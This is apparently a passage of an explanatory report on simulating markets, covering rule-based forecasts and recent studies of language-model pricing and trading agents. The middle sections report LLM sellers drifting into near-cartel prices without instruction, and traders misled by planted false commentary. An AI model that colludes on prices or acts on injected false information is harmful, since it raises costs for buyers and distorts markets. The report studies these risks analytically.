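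Two reports provide independent evidence about what happened next. *Securities Markets* (2005), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared trading in the year before the change with trading up to late 2004. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) gives early figures from a report that Nasdaq filed about two months after the change.

| Prediction | What happened |
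|---|---|
| Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600%. | It rose 1% in the first two months (PLANSPONSOR). |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective. | Traders stepped ahead of large orders by a penny, and big investors became less willing to display such orders (GAO). |
| Prices will reflect true value less well. | The evidence for this is strong but indirect (Outkin). |
| Market makers will change strategy abruptly. | They did, as they had after an earlier tick reduction in 1997 (Outkin). |
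| Spreads may cluster around certain values more often. | Quotes clustered noticeably (Outkin). |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous. | Trading costs fell for both small and large investors (GAO). |

Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of the six predictions as correct but doesn't say which one failed. The volume forecast seems the most likely to have failed, although two months is a short time to judge it and share prices were falling. The prediction in the sixth row also looks doubtful, but lower trading costs don't show what happened to investors' wealth. The score is less impressive because three of the predictions say only that something "may" happen.

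The list omits the most important wrong prediction. Bonabeau reported simulation results suggesting that a smaller tick could widen the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is the main cost of trading for a small investor. Most professionals expected it to narrow. GAO found that the average quoted spread on Nasdaq stocks fell by 68%, and a measure based on actual trade prices fell by 59%. Other changes contributed, including the growth of electronic trading, but it's hard to argue that the smaller tick widened spreads.

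Outkin also lists among the project's results that market makers remained profitable after the change. But their actual revenues fell by more than 70% between 2000 and 2004, and their number fell from almost 500 to about 260. This was partly due to the end of the dot-com boom, which the model wasn't built to predict.

The mechanism in the model was real, since traders did step ahead of each other and displayed fewer shares. Furfine (2003), in *Decimalization and market liquidity*, likewise found narrower spreads but fewer shares on offer at those prices. But competition between dealers evidently narrowed spreads more than parasites widened them, and the simulation got this balance wrong. Later simulations haven't settled whether a smaller tick helps. In one, spreads widened as the tick grew, but in another, where traders learned by trial and error, a smaller tick did not improve the market.

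Outsiders would find the original hard to check. Outkin's short ODD description refers readers to a book for most of the details, and it lists programming techniques under "design concepts". The trading records the team used aren't generally available either.

### Forecasting the Austrian economy

A stricter test is to make numerical forecasts and compare their errors with those of rival methods. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) does this for Austria. According to slides from the Austrian research institute WIFO, the model has about 9 million individuals and 600,000 firms, roughly one simulated actor for each real one. The firms belong to 64 industries, and the model also includes banks and a government.

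The actors follow simple rules. For example, they forecast growth and inflation from recent values to decide how much to produce or spend. Most of the model's parameters come directly from national accounts, the census and business records. This matters because critics have long complained that agent-based models have so many adjustable parameters that they can fit any past data.

For each forecast, Poledna and colleagues set the model to match the Austrian economy in a particular quarter, ran it forward many times with random shocks, and compared the results with data from later quarters. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. They compared the model's accuracy with that of statistical models that extrapolate from a few economic series, and of a type of model common at central banks, in which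 households and firms plan ahead rationally.

Poledna and colleagues concluded that the agent-based model could compete with both types of standard model in forecasting variables such as output, inflation, consumption and investment. They believe it was the first to do so. This is an achievement for a method that critics had dismissed as unable to forecast. But a statistical model with a handful of variables takes far less work to build, so matching its accuracy doesn't justify simulating 9 million people. The main benefit of the simulation is its detail, which allowed them to estimate how COVID-19 lockdowns would affect the economy and to break forecasts down by industry. However, the comparisons with standard models were about national totals, so they provide less evidence that the details are right.

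The marketplace operator would start with less relevant data than Poledna and colleagues, who had years of official statistics on an economy whose basic workings change slowly. The operator has good records of its own, but none from a period when AI agents made 80% of the decisions.

### A forecast of Sweden's epidemic

In April 2020, researchers simulated the spread of COVID-19 through Sweden's population, person by person. Under the government's relatively light restrictions, the model projected that demand for intensive care would peak in May at more than 40 times the country's pre-pandemic capacity. It projected 96,000 deaths by the end of June, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000. Sweden recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths in that period.

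The intensive-care units weren't overrun either. This may be partly because hospitals considered patients' chances of survival when deciding whom to admit, according to a University of Virginia report on a later analysis by Peter Kasson, who co-wrote the forecast, and other researchers. Older patients with confirmed infections were more likely to die than to enter intensive care. This kept demand for beds down but can't explain why deaths were so far below the forecast. Kasson's main conclusion was that "individual actions matter". Many Swedes stayed at home and took precautions without being ordered to.

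Other modellers later assumed moderate to strong physical distancing, and their results fitted Sweden's deaths and hospital demand up to the end of May. In their model, demand for intensive care without distancing was about 20 times capacity. They already knew what had happened, but the comparison shows how much the results depended on this one assumption.

The forecast underestimated a second-order consequence, people's response to the epidemic. Its stated range did not account for this error because it covered only uncertainty within the model's assumptions. A marketplace simulation would fail in the same way if buyers kept shopping as usual while prices changed wildly, or if sellers never switched off an agent that was losing money. Before running any simulation, the modeller should ask what each actor would do if the predicted disaster began to happen, and write a rule for that response.

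### When to use programmed rules

A modeller can also have a language model play each actor. Sellers played this way can drive prices below cost too, without anyone writing a rule for it. But programmed rules have advantages for many questions.

Simulations with programmed rules are much cheaper to run than simulations in which a language model makes each decision. Suppose 1,000 sellers reprice every hour for two years, making about 17.5 million decisions. If a language model made each decision for a tenth of a cent, one run would cost about $17,500. With programmed rules, the electricity would cost very little. Greenwald and Kephart ran simulations of 100 million steps each in 1999.

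One run is rarely enough. If a disaster happens in 1% of runs, the modeller needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At the price above, those runs would cost over $5 million. The modeller also has to repeat them for each policy, and again for every assumption varied in a sensitivity analysis.

Programmed rules are also easier to inspect than language models. When the price falls below cost, the modeller can find the line of code responsible, change it and run the simulation again with the same random numbers. Any difference in the result then comes from that change. A language model can explain its choice, but the explanation may not give the real cause, and the provider may replace the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

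Kephart and Greenwald point out that economists use equations to approximate how people behave, whereas a pricing program does exactly what its equations specify. An operator whose sellers use such programs could therefore put the real code into the simulation. For agents built on language models, a programmed rule is only a guess at how they will behave, and it is most reliable for routine decisions that the operator has already observed thousands of times.

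### Behaviour nobody programmed

A rule-based simulation can produce surprising results, but only from moves that the modeller has allowed. A simulated seller programmed only to choose a price cannot cheat, complain to a regulator or sell something else.

Letting simulated actors learn helps to some extent. The Nasdaq team did this because the exchange wanted to find strategies that no real trader had discovered yet. Bonabeau describes a simulation of internet service providers in which one provider stopped charging a monthly fee and relied on advertising income. Bonabeau says the model "discovered" this business and predicted that it would be unstable. But real free providers existed by the time Bonabeau's article appeared, and the simulation could produce this strategy only because the program already allowed for a fee of zero and income from advertising.

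In the 2019 slides, Outkin lists ways real participants can invalidate a market model. They can refuse to take part, move to a different market, find an unforeseen strategy, lobby whoever sets the rules, or set up a trading venue with its own rules. A modeller can add any of these to the program after thinking of it, but cannot list every such action in advance.

In the marketplace, for example, a seller losing to cheaper rivals might sell the same kettle under a new name with a slightly different plug, so that buying agents no longer recognise it as the same product. Buyers would then compare fewer sellers, and prices might rise again. None of the pricing simulations above could produce this, because their sellers all offer an identical product and can change only its price.

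## Simulations that use language-model agents

A simulated seller that follows programmed rules can relist a product under a new name only if the modeller included that move. A language model in the same role might do so without being programmed to, because it chooses its actions based on a description of its situation. In recent simulations, researchers have had language models set prices, sell used cars and trade shares. Some of these markets ended in a wave of bankruptcies, while in others prices stayed close to cartel levels.

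### Replacing the rule with a model

In a rule-based market simulation, a line of code calculates a seller's next price from current prices. With a language-model agent, the program instead describes the market in text, sends that text to the model with standing instructions, and reads the price from the reply. Ordinary code then collects every actor's reply, works out who sold what, updates the records and writes the text for the next round.

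Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, prints the full text that each simulated seller receives. The standing instructions give the model the role of pricing manager at one of four firms and the goal of maximising the firm's long-run profit. They also state the cost of supplying a unit (1.00) and the allowed price range (0 to 5). Each round, the model receives a table of the last 20 rounds with all four firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It must reply with a price, a plan, and an "insight" about what it has learned, the last two each at most 40 words. The program copies both notes into the next round's message. The model has no other memory, so anything older than 20 rounds is lost unless it is in a note.

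Lee's program uses an equation to divide buyers among the firms according to their prices. The models aren't given the equation, so they have to learn from their own sales how buyers respond. Their instructions include nothing about undercutting or cooperation.

The modeller doesn't write a pricing rule but still decides what each actor sees, remembers and may do, and how the market clears. The sellers in Lee's simulation can reply only with a price and two notes, so they couldn't relist a kettle either.

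### Price wars and bankruptcies

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates five firms selling the same product for 365 days. Each day, a firm sees some of its rivals' prices from the day before, its own cash and stock, and its own records for the last three days. It then sets a price and buys stock at $1 a unit. About 30 buyers arrive on an average day, and each compares a few firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overheads and leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero.

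In each run without special instructions, all five firms used the same language model. These are the results when each buyer compared three firms:

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price (cost = $1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, much like sellers with a programmed undercutting rule. Most failed, and the survivors then charged monopoly prices of more than three times cost. The Sonnet firms avoided this collapse in an identical market, so the environment alone didn't make it inevitable.

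It did make survival difficult. With 30 buyers a day and five firms, the average firm has six customers a day. If each buys one unit, the firm has to charge about 33 cents above cost to pay its overheads. The formula for profit also includes a 5% tax on the firm's cash, apparently every day. A firm that sold nothing would then run out of money in 51 days instead of 250, so it couldn't save up to outlast a price war.

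Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times. Three runs contain 15 firms, so the figures of 87%, 67% and 0% correspond to 13, 10 and 0 firms. Firms in the same market also tend to fail together, so the evidence is closer to three observations than to 15. Even if 63% of all Sonnet markets had at least one bankruptcy, three runs would all have none about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Twenty runs without a bankruptcy would rule out any rate above 14% at the same 5% threshold.

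Cost is one reason for running so few. Lee's study, with 20 runs per setting, took 176,000 calls to language models.

### When buyers see more prices

Karten and colleagues also instructed some firms to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. When each buyer saw only one firm, three of these "stabilizing firms" out of five kept the bankruptcy rate between 13% and 20% for all three models. When each buyer compared three firms, three stabilizing firms still left more than 80% of firms bankrupt for Gemini and GPT. With Gemini, the rate fell to 7% only when all five firms had the instruction.

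When buyers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction. As in the rule-based price war, if every buyer sees every price, a firm that isn't the cheapest sells nothing, so it can go bankrupt even when no firm is selling below cost.

These percentages are imprecise. For GPT, the bankruptcy rate rose from 67% with no stabilizing firms to above 80% with three. It is hard to see why firms that hold their prices up would make a price war worse, so the increase is probably due to chance.

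Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, on simulated markets like these. Before training, none of the ordinary firms competing with it survived. Afterwards 68% did, apparently because one reliable seller stopped prices from spiralling down. But the trained firm's rivals used a fixed copy of the original model, so the result doesn't show what would happen if rivals learned to exploit a firm that never joins a price war.

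### One seller with many names

In a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Sellers know each car's quality and write its description. Buyers see up to five listings with prices and the sellers' reputations, and they learn the true quality only after paying. They then vote on whether the description was accurate, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among the last ten it received.

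One dishonest actor runs several of the 12 accounts, each with its own writing style, and advertises poor cars as good ones. When an account's reputation falls below 0.3, the actor closes it and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

The dishonest actor took less than 5% of all revenue with three false accounts. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. The buyers were therefore avoiding most of the bad cars, since the dishonest actor controlled three-quarters of the accounts. But they also became reluctant to buy at all, and bids fell from about ten a round to six. Because of this lost trade, the fraud hurt the market more than the dishonest actor's revenue suggests.

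The buyers could have done better by using sellers' reputations consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while those of the false accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Instructing buyers to check each price and reputation against the description cut the dishonest actor's share of revenue by about 30% when that actor ran six accounts.

Replacing an account that has a bad reputation works only because a new one is free and starts with a good reputation. The marketplace operator could charge a deposit for new accounts or start them with no reputation, and rerun the simulation to see how many honest newcomers the change would deter.

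### Prices that stay high

Other simulated markets had the opposite problem. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which three sellers offered an identical product for ten rounds. Supplying one unit cost 10. In each round, every seller posted a price and could send the others a short message, and the lowest price won the sale. A run counted as collusion if prices gradually rose, or if they stayed high without undercutting, with a winning price of at least 15.

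The researchers tried three sets of instructions, with five runs of each. None of them mentioned collusion.

| Instructions | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| The rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the persona made collusion more likely, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If three collusive runs were scattered at random over the ten runs in the last two rows, there would be a one in six chance of all three landing in the same row. A safer conclusion is that collusion appeared in 4 of 15 runs without anyone asking for it. The definition of collusion is also broad, since it includes a price that rises slowly but stays close to cost. And because the sellers could send messages, the experiment doesn't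 show whether they could have kept prices up without them.

Lee tested this without messages, running each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. The outcome is an index of profit:

(average profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if firms earn what they would under ordinary competition (at a price of 1.33) and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel (at a price of 2.05). Lee used each developer's cheapest model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four firms used the same model, the average index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

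In 14 of the 20 runs, the prices of GPT's firms drifted so far above the cartel price that many buyers stopped buying, which hurt both the firms and the buyers. GPT's score was negative, so an operator that looked only at sellers' profits would mistake this for healthy competition.

The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of mixing depended on which models competed. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 0.92, the highest level, while markets with one firm of each model averaged only 0.02. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00, which set a high starting point, and DeepSeek firms earned the most in mixed markets by charging slightly less than the others. A rule against one dominant model family, which looked promising in the cross-impact analysis, might therefore do little to lower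 high prices.

### Why some markets collude and others crash

The choice of model explains part of the difference, but the same model can produce both outcomes. In Karten and colleagues' market, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), four sellers run by Gemini 3 Flash competed in a market where the cheapest seller takes every buyer. From round 74 of 300, all four charged the highest price allowed and split the profit equally. This was a single run, and in a similar run with three sellers the price kept collapsing and recovering. No seller went out of business in either run.

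Bichler and colleagues also tested how a pricing agent's design affects prices. In one design, the model sets a new price every round and receives the full record of recent prices, including its rival's. In another, it receives only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns a probability to each possible price, and the program draws prices at random from that distribution until the next update. When two sellers with the first design competed for the same buyers, prices stayed high and buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% under the second design.

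To find out which feature was responsible, the researchers changed the features one at a time in a market with slightly different products. They measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (cartel). The first design scored close to 1. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the score, and the complete second design scored 0.13. Shortening the record or having the model give probabilities instead of a price made little difference by itself. The researchers ran each version only five times, and results varied widely for some versions, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

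The models' notes suggest a reason. When a model could see its rival's prices and the full record, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when it had only a summary and couldn't see those prices. A seller that watches its rival may decide against undercutting because it expects the rival to respond, while one that sees only its own profits looks for the price that has been selling best, which is often a little lower than its last one. Notes don't always reveal a model's real reasons, but these fit the models' behaviour.

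The four studies of pricing differ in several ways that could matter:

| Study | What a seller sees of its rivals | Can sellers fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues | Some of yesterday's prices | Yes | Price wars with two models, stable prices with one |
| Huang and colleagues | Prices and messages | No | High or rising prices in 4 of 15 runs |
| Lee | 20 rounds of prices | No | From competitive to near-cartel profits, depending on the models |
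| Bichler and colleagues, full record | The record of recent prices | No | High prices |
| Bichler and colleagues, summary | Nothing | No | Prices close to cost |

The firms in Karten and colleagues' simulation had less information about their rivals than the sellers in most of the high-price markets, which fits Bichler and colleagues' results. But limited information explains only why prices would fall towards cost, and two other features of the simulation's design could push them below it.

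When sellers can go bankrupt, selling at a loss may be profitable overall, because the last remaining firm gets the whole market and can charge over $3 for something that costs $1. Without bankruptcy, a price war only lowers everyone's profit while it lasts. A firm that is almost out of cash also has little reason to protect next month's prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the related prediction that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because impatient sellers gain more from undercutting.

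The other difference is when sellers pay for their stock. In Karten and colleagues' study, firms pay for goods before they know how many they will sell. Once a firm has paid for a unit, selling it for 60 cents is better than not selling it. In the other three studies, sellers pay the cost of a unit only when they sell it, so a sale below cost always loses money.

None of these studies varied bankruptcy or stock separately, so this explanation is untested. The operator could test it by running its own simulation with and without each feature. Real sellers can go bankrupt and hold stock, so a simulation without these features is more likely to miss a price war. It is also unclear how far any of these results would carry over to a real marketplace.

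### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Pricing agents react to each other, but agents can also cause problems by reacting in the same way to the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different models react. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the price's distance from the asset's true value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. For each scenario, they averaged five answers from each model.

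A good trader buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response from its trades. The remainder was the part of each trade that the gap didn't explain, such as a tendency to follow trends. They then calculated the correlation between these remainders for each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

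Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. The researchers measured general capability with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings based on users' votes. A pair's average MMLU-Pro score and whether the two models had the same developer together explained 58% of the variation in correlation, compared with 47.5% when user ratings replaced the MMLU-Pro scores. Having the same developer made no significant difference by itself, so buying agents from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to.

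One unusual model could affect the result a great deal, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. The remainders also aren't all errors. If analysts' views contain useful information, strong models may agree on how to use it.

### The variance floor

The formula given earlier for correlated errors shows how much this correlation stops a crowd of agents from cancelling out its members' quirks. Let s be the variance of one agent's remainder and r the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The formula adds N variances, each equal to s, and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs, and divides the total by N²:

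Var = (Ns + N(N − 1)rs)/N² = (1 − r)s/N + rs

The second term, rs, is a floor that no number of agents can get below.

Ross and colleagues found a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so r is about 0.48. For eight agents, the formula gives a variance of 0.011/8 + 0.010, or about 0.0114. The table compares this with the variance for agents whose remainders are independent, which is s/N because r is zero.

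| Number of agents | Variance if correlated | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Increasing the number of agents from 8 to 1,000 reduces the variance by more than 99% if the agents are independent, but by only 12% if they are correlated. A thousand correlated agents produce about the same variance as two independent ones.

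Ross and colleagues checked the formula by drawing groups of two to eight models, and the results followed the curve closely, but the figure for 1,000 is an extrapolation. Averaging five answers per scenario removes some of the randomness in each answer, so the models look more alike than they are in any single decision. The averaging doesn't affect the floor, because random differences between answers add to s but not to the covariance rs.

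In the marketplace, the floor would probably be higher, because many sellers would use copies of the same model, and two copies are normally more alike than two different models. Mixing models removes the correlation that comes from shared training but not the correlation that comes from shared circumstances. For example, if every agent reads the same wholesale price index, an error in the index affects all of them, whichever models they use.

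### Shared information, accurate and false

Ross and colleagues then put models in a simulated market to see when similar behaviour does harm. A single asset is worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66 of 100. Each AI trader sees the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the true value, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. The other traders place random orders. After each round, the price changes according to

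new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold)/N,

where N is the number of traders and δ determines how strongly orders move the price.

The researchers ran the market five times for each setting, with one model playing all the AI traders in each run. The price stayed closer to the true value as the AI traders' share of the market grew. When every trader was an AI, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest of the three models had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously. The AI traders' similar behaviour helped here because they were all pushing the price in the right direction. But this was an easy test, because the AI traders were told roughly what the asset was worth and the traders they replaced traded at random.

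In the next experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was a mix of harmless remarks, and the AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower estimate. A trader who believed this would think an asset worth $120 was worth roughly $90.

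With false commentary, adding AI traders made prices less accurate. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but with false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

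These figures come from three runs per setting, but the effect is large and appeared with all three models. The test is harsher than real markets, where traders rarely hear a single unanimous message and can look for other sources. It is still relevant to the marketplace, where thousands of pricing agents might rely on one supplier's cost data. If that data were wrong, or someone tampered with it, adding more agents would only spread the error.

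However, the market runs don't test the claim in the paper's title, because every AI trader in a run used the same model. They can't show whether a mixture of strong models is riskier than a mixture of weak ones. Ross and colleagues showed that stronger models behave more alike and that shared errors can damage a market, but they didn't connect the two in one experiment.

### How many harmful agents it takes

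False information can also start with a few dishonest agents and spread, rather than reach everyone from one source. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated societies of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, the harmful agents run a "pump and dump", talking up an asset to raise its price and then selling it. A run counts as a collapse if their message spreads widely and either the price moves far from normal or trading becomes very difficult.

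The researchers ran each setting 12 times. Collapse was rare with few harmful agents but became common over a narrow range as their share increased. In a society of 100, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of agents were harmful, or about five agents. In a society of 2,000, it reached 50% at 2.2%, or 44 agents. An attacker on a large platform therefore needs more accounts but a smaller share of the total. Since one person can run many accounts, as in the used-car market, controlling 44 may not be difficult.

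How far messages could travel affected the risk of collapse more than how readily agents conformed. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the harmful share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist had no clear effect. When harmful messages could reach only the attackers' direct contacts, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every share tested. Platforms may therefore do better to limit how often agents can forward messages than to try to make each agent more sceptical.

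These results are limited evidence about language models, because only 5 to 10 agents in each run used one and the rest followed programmed rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the threshold still fell as the society grew, from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3% at 1,000. The pattern therefore comes mainly from the rules and the network. A society made up entirely of language-model agents might behave differently.

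### Capability and failure

Ross and colleagues conclude that more capable models can create greater risks for a whole system. However, when Karten and colleagues scored 20 models from 0 to 1 on a combination of market stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit, a model's size did not predict its score. Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.57, while Gemma 3 27B, with 27 billion, scored 0.35. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, both with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72 and 0.18.

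The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured capability differently and looked at different outcomes. Ross and colleagues used test scores, while Karten and colleagues compared model sizes, and a new small model can be more capable than an old large one. Ross and colleagues' result about capability concerns how similar different models are to each other. In Karten and colleagues' price-war tests without extra instructions, all five firms used the same model, so they were near-copies of each other whether that model was weak or strong.

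Greater similarity can help or harm agents. It helped Ross and colleagues' traders when their information was accurate and hurt them when it was false. In a pricing market, five similar firms can stay in business if they all hold their prices steady, but not if they all undercut each other. Capability may make agents more alike without determining whether they hold prices steady or undercut each other.

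Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in one study and poorly in the other. In the price-war market where buyers compared three firms, it was the only one of the three main models whose firms all survived. In the market with false commentary, its traders moved the price in the wrong direction more often than those of any other model. A good result in one simulated market is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. The operator should test each widely used model against both price wars and false data, using the instructions and information that the sellers' agents would receive.

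## Checking whether a simulation can be trusted

A simulation produces an answer whether or not it resembles the real marketplace. Validation means testing whether a model matches the real system well enough for the decision it is meant to inform. If every simulated price is ten cents too high, an operator may still be able to use the simulation to learn whether holding AI agents at 20% of decisions would prevent price collapses, but the same error would make a forecast of sellers' profits useless.

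Modellers first check the program, then compare its results with increasingly demanding evidence. Passing a later check means little if the simulation has failed an earlier one.

### From code to prediction

In code verification, the modeller checks that the program matches its description. One way is to run a case with a known answer. In the rule-based price war, for example, the price should first fall below cost in round 41. If it does so in round 5, the program is updating the sellers one at a time instead of all together. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that some published findings from older agent-based models turned out to result from software bugs. With language-model sellers, the code that reads their replies also needs testing, because a program that took the last number in "$1.05, down from $1.50" would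 miss a price cut.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its results match past data. A close match is weak evidence for the model if it has many adjustable parameters, as the recalibration of World3 showed. It is safer to measure parameters directly where possible and adjust only the rest. When language models play the actors, a modeller can also reword their instructions until they behave as expected. This is also calibration, but there is no way to count the parameters being adjusted.

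The modeller then checks whether the model reproduces known patterns that were not used to calibrate it. Matching one pattern is not enough, because several mechanisms could produce it, as with segregation in Schelling's model. With a single set of parameters, the marketplace model should reproduce how often prices changed before launch, how much they differed between sellers and how many orders buyers cancelled.

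A harder test is to predict data that the modeller has not used, such as the last three months of a year after fitting the model to the first nine. The test data should come later than the fitting data, or information from the future can leak into the model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 AI trading systems whose developers had tested them in real, simulated or historical markets. Only 50 of the studies reported splitting their data by time, and only 47 reported including transaction costs. Some of the others may have done so without reporting it.

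Language models create another leak because their training data may describe the test period. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may then reproduce memorized events when the modeller thinks it is simulating them. A fair test needs events from after the model's training data ends, or private records such as the operator's own.

### Sensitivity analysis and replication

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a simulation's results change when its inputs do. Wouter Edeling and colleagues applied it to CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that influenced Britain's decision to lock down in March 2020. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the model's 940 input parameters, and that the model magnified uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300%.

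Compound growth is one way a model can magnify uncertainty. Infections that grow by 20% a week increase 38-fold in 20 weeks, while at 30% a week they increase 190-fold. Raising the growth rate by half therefore makes the final number about five times as large.

According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three parameters caused half of the variation in the simulation results: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolated and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two depend on how people behave, which is hard to model but which governments can influence. A sensitivity analysis can therefore show planners what to measure and where a policy might have the most effect.

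Varying the parameters did not account for all of CovidSim's errors. Edeling and colleagues also found that the model described later data poorly, and concluded that its structure and assumed scenarios added further uncertainty. The real outcome can fall outside the range of results produced by varying the parameters, as it did in the Swedish forecast.

A model can also have a suitable structure and still lack good inputs. Cornell University used a simulation in summer 2020 to decide whether to bring students back to campus. The model could produce the following academic year's infection curves, according to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, but in June nobody had accurate measurements of some key parameters for college students. The modellers set a plausible range for each parameter and tested 2,000 combinations.

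Testing every combination of parameter values is rarely possible. Five values for each of 12 parameters would make about 244 million combinations. The combinations to test were instead chosen with a Latin hypercube design, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are combinations to test and uses every slice once. All the parameters vary together, so the analysis can pick up effects that appear only when two of them change.

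The last check is replication, in which a second team rebuilds the model from its description and tries to get the same results. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers who tried this with older agent-based models almost never succeeded. A full ODD description helps, but for a simulation that uses language models, the second team also needs the exact model version, the settings, the instructions and all the replies. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the team can check how the program processed the old replies but can't generate new ones.

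### Language models in the role of people

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which simulated actors interacted, to learn how researchers checked whether language models playing people behaved like real people. They found the studies through a literature search from March 2025.

Fourteen studies relied mainly on a loose comparison with well-known social patterns, and 12 on the judgment of people or other language models. Twelve used a comparison with data from real people as a main test. Only one relied mainly on checks of internal consistency, such as a sensitivity analysis. Some studies had more than one main method. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that even the most rigorous studies had not adequately shown that their models were accurate enough for their purpose.

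Many of the judges rated believability. In an influential simulation of a small town, for example, researchers interviewed the simulated residents and judged whether each answer suited the resident's personality and memories. This tests how well a model stays in character, not how accurately it predicts behaviour. A simulated shopper might give a convincing account of leaving the marketplace after being overcharged, but the operator needs to know whether 2% or 20% of real shoppers would leave.

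A simulation can also reproduce a real pattern but get its size wrong. In one of the reviewed studies, simulated Reddit users tended to vote the same way as an early "like" or "dislike" on a comment, as people do, but the effect was stronger. A planner who used that simulation to predict how fast a rumour would spread would probably overestimate the speed.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation in behaviour found less among language models than among people. If real buyers leave the marketplace once prices swing by more than they can tolerate, and their limits are spread evenly between 5% and 50%, a 10% swing would drive away 11% of them and a 30% swing 56%. If every simulated buyer had the average limit of 27.5%, a 10% swing would drive away nobody and a 30% swing would drive away everyone.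 The simulation would miss the early losses and then show a sudden collapse that would not happen in the real marketplace.

### Wording and model versions

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed a young field, and better tests have appeared since. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small changes in how researchers present a simulation to a model affect the results. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing.

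The instructions described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When the researchers changed this description from a plain paragraph to a bulleted list with the same meaning, the cooperation rate fell by 76 percentage points. The same kind of format change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format didn't matter.

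Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, but changing how the record of past rounds was presented made little difference, so it is hard to predict which details are harmless. Newer models may be less sensitive to format, but the differences between these four models are a reason to check each new version, including updates to a model that has already passed.

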